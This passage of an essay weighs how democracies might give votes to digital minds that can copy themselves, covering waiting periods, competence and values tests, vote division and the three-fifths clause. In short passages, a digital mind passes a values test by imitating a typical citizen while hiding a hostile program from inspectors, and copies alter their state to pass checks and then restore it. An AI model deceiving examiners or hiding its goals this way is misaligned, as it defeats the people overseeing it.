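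In 1767, Parliament barred shareholders from voting until they had held their stock for six months. This made it more expensive to transfer stock temporarily for its votes. At 5 percent interest, £500 costs about ten shillings to borrow for a week and £12 10s. for half a year. But shareholders also received dividends while they waited, which offset some of the interest. Similarly, a digital copy who works during a waiting period could earn enough to cover the cost of running her.

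Six months seems to have been too short, because the Regulating Act of 1773 extended the wait to a year. The voting rules also changed, to a scale that Bowen gives as one vote for £1,000 of stock, two for £3,000 and further votes for larger holdings. Before 1773, a shareholder with £3,000 of stock had one vote if he kept it all and six if he split it among friends. Afterwards, he had two votes if he kept it and three if he split it. The change reduced the advantage of splitting from six times as many votes to one and a half times, which a delay alone could not do, but it did so partly by openly giving rich shareholders more votes.

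### Party members and borrowed tokens

Political parties face a similar problem when their members choose candidates. In branch stacking, a faction recruits people to a local branch for their votes and often pays their fees. In 2022, Operation Watts, an investigation into such practices in the Labor Party in Victoria, Australia, found that people on public salaries had done factional work, so taxpayers had covered part of the cost.

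If a party makes new members wait to vote, a faction that recruits them has to pay their fees for longer. Suppose membership costs $50 a year and members must wait two years to vote. The faction would then pay $100 for each vote instead of $50, and it would have to keep its recruits enrolled during the wait. This is a modest obstacle for an organization that plans to control a branch for a decade.

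A delay works much better against borrowed votes. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, let people vote in proportion to their deposits, with no holding period. In April 2022, an attacker took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used the money to gain enough votes to approve a proposal that handed over the project's funds, then repaid the loan.

A holding period of even one day would have defeated this attack, because nobody can hold a flash loan overnight. It would also stop an attacker who rents hardware for an afternoon, fills it with copies who vote, and then deletes them. Against attacks that rely on speed, a week's delay might work nearly as well as seven years. The longer delay mainly makes attacks planned in advance more expensive.

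### Competence tests

A competence test is a reasonable way to decide when an infant AI is ready to vote. Digital minds may mature at very different rates, so a test could be more accurate than a fixed age. However, it does very little against copying, because copies have all the abilities of the original, and if the original passes, 1,000 copies would pass too.

A few copies may fail by chance, but the attacker can make replacements. If each copy has a 90 percent chance of passing, she needs about 446 copies to get 401 voters. At $1 per copy, the failures cost her $45.

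Preparing voters for a difficult test is also cheaper for an attacker who uses digital minds. A movement that wants 401 humans to pass must teach each of them, while the attacker can teach one digital mind and then copy it. If the teaching costs $40,100, that is $100 per voter for 401 voters, and the cost per voter falls as the attacker makes more copies.

A harder test could make the attack easier. Suppose all voters, old and new, have to pass, and half of each side fails. The majority then has 2,600 votes and the minority 2,400, so the lead shrinks from 400 to 200. An attacker whose original can pass then needs 201 copies instead of 401.

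A maturity test could look for independent judgment instead of knowledge, by asking whether a new mind can explain her opinions, consider objections and refuse her creator's orders. This could exclude a mind built to obey. But a copy can defend her opinions just as well as the original can. An examiner who failed her for agreeing with her creator would also have to fail many human adults who vote as their parents do.

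Another commenter under *Ideas wanted* suggested waiting until new minds had demonstrably absorbed the values of the rest of the population. A reply described how a mind could cheat by learning to imitate a typical citizen so well that no examiner could tell the difference in any practical amount of time, while running a hostile program in a form inspectors could not read.

Honest minds would have as much reason to worry about a test of values. An electorate that splits 52 to 48 has no single set of political values for new minds to absorb. If the examiners belonged to the majority, they could reject new minds who sincerely agreed with the minority and admit those who agreed with the majority. The majority would then control who joined the electorate without copying anyone.

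### Requiring copies to become different

Of the three rules, only a divergence requirement depends on whether a copy adds a new point of view to the electorate. The obvious way to defeat it is to vary copies superficially, but it would have weaknesses even if officials could measure difference perfectly.

If the law only compares each copy with the original, an attacker could get around it by changing the original instead of the copies. A single large alteration to the original would make all 401 copies different from her, although they would remain identical to one another. To detect this, officials would have to compare every member of the group with every other, which for 402 minds means 80,601 comparisons.

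Changes to a digital mind can also be temporary. The attacker could save each copy's state, alter her enough to pass the comparison, and restore the saved state once she was on the roll. To catch this, officials would have to repeat the comparison on election day, but that would also take the vote away from honest copies who had lived apart for years and gradually come to agree again.

The requirement can also exclude people with good reasons for staying the same. Suppose two copies of a doctor work in different hospitals for 20 years, make separate friends and raise separate families, but never change their characters or opinions. Under a strict requirement, neither gets the vote, while a third copy who takes up a new religion and moves abroad in her first month might qualify at once.

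Selection could make loyal copies more common over time, as the objection in the 2013 discussion predicted. Suppose two movements begin with 100 digital members each, and each member divides in two every year. Each year, 1 percent of members leave the first movement and 20 percent leave the second. After ten years, the first movement has about 92,600 members and the second about 11,000. This can happen without anyone in the first movement intending it, as long as its members are slow to change their minds and their copies share that trait.

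Another commenter in that discussion expected political families to become much stronger among uploads. Human children tend to share their parents' politics and religion, but parents cannot control this very precisely. An upload could design altered copies of herself with more precision and produce a new generation much sooner. If the law required those copies to differ from her, she could choose the differences.

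## Whether copies may fairly be given less than a full vote

Every rule so far protects the majority by taking voting weight from people who have done nothing wrong. When a digital mind makes 1,000 copies of herself the week before an election, the decision is hers, not the copies'. The copies must still obey the laws the winners pass, and the state can tax or imprison them like anyone else. If they are adults in everything but age, they seem to have as strong a claim to a vote as she does.

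### The case for a full vote

Schwitzgebel's example of Shriya shows what a copy might suffer without a vote. Shriya works as a scientist while her duplicate stays at home with a newborn. He thinks the duplicate probably deserves half of Shriya's money and the same rights to healthcare, privacy and free movement. He also warns of a case in which Shriya, who loves science and hates housework, creates a miserable homemaker who can't leave. If the duplicate couldn't vote, Shriya would have a say in whether the law let duplicates leave home, but her duplicate would not.

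Shulman and Bostrom propose a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination" that supports the duplicate's claim to a full vote. Under this principle, two beings who function alike and have the same experiences have equal moral status, even if they came into existence differently. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings made of different materials. A law that divided votes among digital copies but not among biological duplicates of humans would therefore need a better justification than the difference in material.

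The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who directs a program on nonhuman minds at New York University, compared copies to twins in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. A twin matters as much as an only child, and he thinks each digital copy would matter as much as if she were the only one. His interviewer found it strange that 8 billion copies of one mind should have as much voting power as the rest of society. Sebo agreed that it feels wrong, but he still thought the copies mattered just as much. He attributed the feeling to a poor fit between their importance and current institutions.

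Moral status alone does not give anyone a vote, since children and foreign residents have moral status but are commonly denied a vote. A reader of Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* points out that no country lets every human vote and that much depends on accident of birth. But these exclusions are poor models for a copy of an adult citizen. Children cannot yet judge political questions well and will vote when they grow up, whereas the copy can already judge as well as the original. Foreign residents can often vote in another country, but the copy has no other country to vote in.

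### Equal status and unequal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman accept that origin makes no difference to moral status but deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more from it, and parents may put their own children first. There may also be overriding practical reasons to treat equals differently in law, for example to limit the political power of copies that result from illegal mass replication.

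The first two reasons do little to justify unequal votes. A copy has as much to gain from a vote as the original, and an election office must not favor some citizens the way a parent favors a child. The case therefore rests on the practical reason, which is serious because one person in the electorate of 10,000 could overturn the majority's decision with 401 copies.

However, Bostrom and Shulman's exception is narrower than most of the rules. It covers only copies that someone made illegally and in large numbers. It doesn't cover a digital mind who lawfully makes one copy to share the childcare, but vote division would leave the original and the copy with half a vote each.

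A law that gave copies less than a full vote would penalize them for what their creator did. Many legal systems once limited the inheritance rights of children born outside marriage, partly to discourage such births. Most have abandoned those limits because the children had done nothing wrong. Defenders of unequal votes could reply that a law that deterred all such copying would harm nobody, since the copies it would penalize would never exist. But people will also make copies for work or company, and those copies would lose voting weight even though nobody made them to win an election.

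Punishing only the creator would be fairer, if it worked. Bostrom and Shulman consider groups of minds created or modified to sacrifice themselves willingly for a shared goal. The threat of personal punishment would not deter such minds, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or its creators. In an election, punishing the creator may not be enough. If an attacker makes 401 copies, wins the vote and goes to prison, but the law she wanted stays in force, she may consider the result worth the sentence. To defeat her goal, the state would have to leave the extra votes uncounted.

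This is a good reason to withhold votes while they could serve the creator's plan, but it barely applies to a copy who has lived apart from her for 50 years. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest, in a different context, that AIs with dangerous goals may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, particularly once the danger has passed. Copies who are dangerous only because there are so many of them seem to have an even stronger claim. A court could, for example, make the creator pay for their hardware.

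### Rules that humans would accept for themselves

Shulman and Bostrom base their case for vote division on the rules that humans would accept if they could duplicate themselves. If they are right, such rules need not express prejudice against machines. But the humans who accept the rules in this thought experiment already exist. They gain protection from other people's copies and give up only the chance to multiply their own votes. The copies, who are not consulted, bear much of the burden.

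This objection is weaker than it looks when the copy is exact. If a digital mind promises to share her vote and then copies herself, the copy remembers making the promise and still finds the reasons for it convincing. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the law holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and that two copies may be more closely related than a person is to herself at a much younger age. They suggest that related copies may share rights and responsibilities. A copy who claimed half of the original's money because she was continuing the same life could hardly disown the promise.

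The argument weakens as the copy becomes less like the person who promised. An attacker may have altered the copy so that she no longer accepts the original's reasons. If a thief made the copy, the original never promised anything. A mind trained from scratch has no earlier self who could have agreed to a cap or a waiting period.

Nobody chooses the constitution she is born under, so a lack of consent cannot be decisive. But a human who dislikes the voting rules grows up to have as much power to change them as any other voter, whereas a group of 1,001 minds who all want to repeal vote division have only one vote between them.

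A fairer test would be to ask which rule someone would choose if she did not know who she would turn out to be. Sebo recommends this test, known as the veil of ignorance, for relations between humans and AI systems. It gives no stable answer about copies, because the rule affects who exists. If the chooser pictures 10,000 original voters and a million copies, she has a 99 percent chance of being a copy, so she might well favor full votes for copies. But if copies add no votes, nobody has an electoral reason to make a million of them. She is then much more likely to be one of the original voters, who want protection from being outvoted by copies.

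A creator could also avoid complaints by designing copies who do not mind having no vote, but their contentment would be weak evidence that the rule is fair to them. Bostrom and Shulman say informed consent does not reliably protect AIs when someone has engineered that consent, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a large exploited underclass. Schwitzgebel's warning about oppressed duplicates would still apply.

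### Whether a copy is one more person to count

Dearnaley rejects the objection's premise that each copy has its own claim to a vote. If only the original biological human counts, copying creates no new claims, so the rule takes nothing away from the copies.

He applies this to more than elections. In his view, the copies share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. Taken literally, this means that a rescuer who could save either two strangers or all 1,001 copies of one upload should save the strangers. This is very hard to accept if each copy can suffer and wants to live, and it conflicts with Sebo's comparison to twins.

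Dearnaley's reasons for giving uploads a vote also count against his view that copies may be given less than a full vote, because a copy would resent second-class citizenship as much as the original upload would. When a reader doubted that human fairness required so much, Dearnaley replied that an advanced society cannot tolerate even a few skilled and deeply disaffected people, because of the damage they could do. By that reasoning, 1,000 resentful copies are a much greater danger than one. The reader suggested that the authorities could switch off troublesome uploads or copy them less often, which shows how badly uploads would need political protection.

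A more modest version of Dearnaley's view would give every copy full moral worth and legal protection but make the group share one vote. Its defenders would have to explain why votes differ from other rights. They could say that one person's freedom of speech usually takes nothing from anyone else's, while each new vote reduces every other voter's share of power. This is a real difference, but humans who come of age and start voting also reduce everyone else's share.

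Whether the difference is enough depends partly on what voting is for. In *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, a set of excerpts from the 2023 interview, Sebo says that if elections exist to gather different perspectives and find the truth, 1,000 minds who reason identically add almost nothing to one. But if they exist to add up preferences, he says, each mind should count even if all of them reason identically. He thinks counting each one might produce a tyranny of the majority but might still be the right outcome on the current understanding of democracy.

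People also need votes to protect themselves, and vote division is least fair when the group's survival is at stake. Suppose the electorate votes on whether to cut off power to one data center during shortages, and all 1,001 minds live there. They could all die, but they share one vote, so two neighbors who want cheaper electricity can outvote them.

The constitution could guarantee each mind enough power to live, whatever the voters wanted. Legislators could also have a duty to consider all 1,001 minds when they make laws. Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a government must consider, from participants, who help make decisions. A copy with a tiny vote could still be a full stakeholder, but she would rely on legislators whose re-election barely depended on her vote.

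### What each rule costs a copy

The rules differ greatly in how much they reduce copies' voting power and for how long. The table below assumes that one voter makes 1,000 copies the week before the first of 50 annual elections, that everyone survives to vote in the last one, and that nobody makes more copies.

| Rule | Votes cast by each copy | Votes cast by all 1,000 copies | Votes cast by the original |
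|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for everyone | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Seven-year waiting period | 43 | 43,000 | 50 |
| Cap of five | 50 for five copies, none for the other 995 | 250 | 50 |
| Vote division or a lineage rule | About 0.05 | About 50 | About 0.05 |

The waiting period is by far the most generous to the copies. It treats them much as the law treats children, and each eventually becomes an equal citizen. But this also helps an attacker, because every loyal copy who gains a vote will use it for her creator's side.

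Vote division leaves the copies with the least voting power on average, apart from the 995 that the cap excludes. But the creator gives up as much as any copy. Under the cap and the waiting period, she loses nothing, and only the copies have to wait or go without votes. If the law must restrict somebody's vote, it seems fair that the person who chose to copy herself should share the burden.

Of these rules, the cap treats identical people most unequally. If only five of 1,000 copies may vote, the other 995 never can, even though they have the same abilities, memories and legal duties. Choosing the five by lottery would at least give each copy an equal chance, unlike letting the creator choose.

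A rule that splits one vote among a lineage also binds the copies' descendants, and over several generations those who inherit a fraction of a vote begin to resemble a hereditary class. Descendants who never met the person who agreed to share the vote have a much stronger complaint than exact copies who agreed to it last week.

A similarity discount has yet another fault, since it can reduce the votes of people whom nobody copied.

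### Partial votes for minds of uncertain status

A legislature might also consider partial votes because it doubts that a digital mind is a person. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel imagines an AI called Billy that has a 15 percent chance of deserving the full rights of a person. A government could give Billy 15 percent of a vote. A rescuer using the same weighting would save one human over six Billies but not over seven.

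Schwitzgebel finds several faults in this approach. If Billy is a person, he is still badly oppressed, and if he isn't, large numbers of Billies could still sway elections without representing anyone. Nobody could precisely justify the 15 percent figure, and some rights cannot be divided sensibly. If the usual fine for cheating someone of $100 is $500, for example, a 15 percent penalty would let anyone who cheated Billy pay $75 and keep a profit.

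Partial votes also do little to stop people from manufacturing voters. If the original 10,000 voters keep full votes and each new copy gets 15 percent of a vote, the minority needs 2,667 copies to win instead of 401. At ten cents per copy, winning costs $266.70 instead of $40.10.

The result would not even be right on average in any particular election. If 10,000 Billies have the same design, probably either all of them are persons or none are. They would get 1,500 votes in total when they deserved either 10,000 or none.

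Voters would also disagree about how likely other kinds of mind are to matter. Sebo fears "perverse hierarchies," in which humans give more weight to humans and AI systems give more weight to AI systems. Whichever group controlled these estimates could use them to reduce the other group's votes.

Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy rights" would be more workable, with Billy having some rights in full and others not at all. Schwitzgebel thinks withholding the rights to vote and reproduce is easier to justify than withholding the rights to speak, travel and be safe from assault, because easy reproduction combined with full votes could have huge and unpredictable political effects. Billy would still be a second-class citizen if he were a person, so Schwitzgebel's main advice is not to create minds of such doubtful status unless it is truly necessary.

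None of this applies to copies of an uploaded citizen. If society already accepts that she is a person, it can hardly claim that her exact copy has only a 15 percent chance of being one.

### What the three-fifths clause did

Fractional votes may remind Americans of the three-fifths clause in the Constitution of 1787. The clause divided seats in the House of Representatives, and certain taxes, among the states by population. It counted all of a state's free people, including free Black residents, plus three fifths of the number it held in slavery. It did not declare an enslaved person to be three fifths of a human being, though people often describe it that way.

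The clause counted three fifths of a state's enslaved people toward its seats in the House. They had no vote, so the clause gave more power to the people who enslaved them. Suppose one state had 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved residents, while another had 420,000 free residents and no slavery. Both counted as 420,000. If every 42,000 people earned a seat, each state would get ten, although the first had far fewer free people. The first state's extra seats would also give it extra votes for president, because a state's electoral votes depend partly on its seats in the House.

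A higher fraction would have made matters worse. The first state would have had nearly 12 seats if its enslaved residents had counted in full and about seven if they had not counted at all. This is why delegates from slave states wanted the full count. The clause lost its purpose when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth replaced it three years later.

Vote division differs from the clause in the most important respect, because each copy casts her own share and can use it against her creator. A cap may be closer to the historical case, because a census may still count the copies who cannot vote, which would give existing voters in their district more power. The comparison is not exact, because a new copy probably agrees with her creator, whereas enslaved people had every reason to oppose their enslavers. But the presence of a copy like Shriya's unhappy homemaker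 could increase the political power of the person who kept her at home.

The clause also shows that a fraction can come from bargaining rather than principle. The delegates borrowed theirs from a 1783 proposal for sharing costs among the states. Vote division has a clearer basis, since the number of minds sharing a vote determines the fraction. Politicians would find it much easier to bargain over the 15 percent in Schwitzgebel's example.

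### Rejecting or rethinking artificial persons

Some scholars would refuse legal personhood to anything that people manufacture, so the question of how much of a vote copies should get would not arise. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. She writes that if anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate were given responsibility, it would become "just a vector of power for capital." She regards the large AI models that are harder to replicate as corporate infrastructure, and adds that corporations are not people either.

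Bryson's worry about replication is well founded, but it does not by itself justify refusing every digital mind a vote. If a mind and her copies share one vote, a rich owner gains no votes by making more copies, though she could still use them to lobby or campaign. The exclusion therefore depends on Bryson's other claim, that no artefact can be a human's peer. In her short post, a reply to a correspondent, she states this claim without defending it and refers readers to longer papers. She does not discuss uploaded humans there, who are the hardest case for her view because they may have voted for decades before being uploaded.

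In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They follow John Rawls, who held that citizens are free and equal because they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue a conception of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could in principle have both abilities without being conscious, though they don't think any current system has them. On their view, such an AI would be a person whether or not people chose to recognize it as one.

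They also oppose grading persons by how conscious they are, which they say would create a caste system. For Rawls, anyone with the two abilities to a minimum degree is fully equal to everyone else, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. They consider it insulting to test an apparently competent citizen's inner life. These objections count strongly against a 15 percent vote but less against vote division, which requires no judgment about how much of a person the copy is.

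Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would rather rethink what different kinds of persons owe one another than conclude that artificial persons should have the same rights as humans. Copying is one of their reasons. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power and need to cooperate. An artificial person that can easily copy itself, limited only by the available computing power, may not fit that assumption. They ask how many votes such a being should have but do not answer, so their position is compatible with a rule that divides votes among copies.

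They also ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions, with something like international law between them. Copies could then have equal votes among themselves without outvoting humans. But the two groups would still have to agree on shared matters such as land and electricity, and if each group had half the say, a human's vote could count for far more than a copy's. A digital mind could also still outvote others in her own group by copying herself.

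### Restricting creation and leaving votes equal

The remaining alternative is to limit how many minds people may create and give every adult mind a full vote. Its great advantage is that no existing adult has to accept a smaller vote than another. The restriction falls on creators, and copies that are never made are not deprived of a vote.

People disagree about whether those missing copies matter. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. On that view, preventing a copy wrongs no one. But Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version would also give people no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and that most people would reject it for such reasons. If good new lives have value, severely limiting copying to keep elections simple could prevent a great many valuable lives.

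The limit also burdens digital minds who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that similar restrictions on humans would infringe their reproductive liberty.

A digital mind might reasonably prefer shared votes to a ban on copying. If Shriya wants one duplicate and is willing to give up half of her vote, a ban stops her from doing something that hardly affects other voters. The duplicate would remember agreeing to the arrangement and would have an ordinary life in most other respects. Giving a copy less than a full vote is probably easiest to defend in this case. It is much harder to defend if the creator makes a million copies or alters them first.

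Restricting creation also gives great power to whoever issues the permits. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to protect humans and animals in the long run may be to create a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve that protection. Each of these minds could have an equal vote, but their creators would still have manufactured voters by choosing the electorate's values in advance, although for a cause that many humans would support.

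Shulman and Bostrom recognize that people might object to such engineering, as they would if parents chose their children's loyalties by altering their genes. They reply that a programmer has no natural default and must give a new mind some preferences. That may excuse an individual programmer, but it does not justify letting the party in power decide which preferences future voters have. A fair system would have to grant permits without regard to the new minds' politics, for example by lottery, and even then creators could choose loyal minds.

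Limits on creating copies also wouldn't settle what to do when someone breaks them. If an attacker secretly made 401 copies, the state could let them vote, and her crime would decide the election, or it could withhold their votes and penalize 401 people for what she did. A state that kept votes equal by restricting copying would therefore still need something like Bostrom and Shulman's exception.
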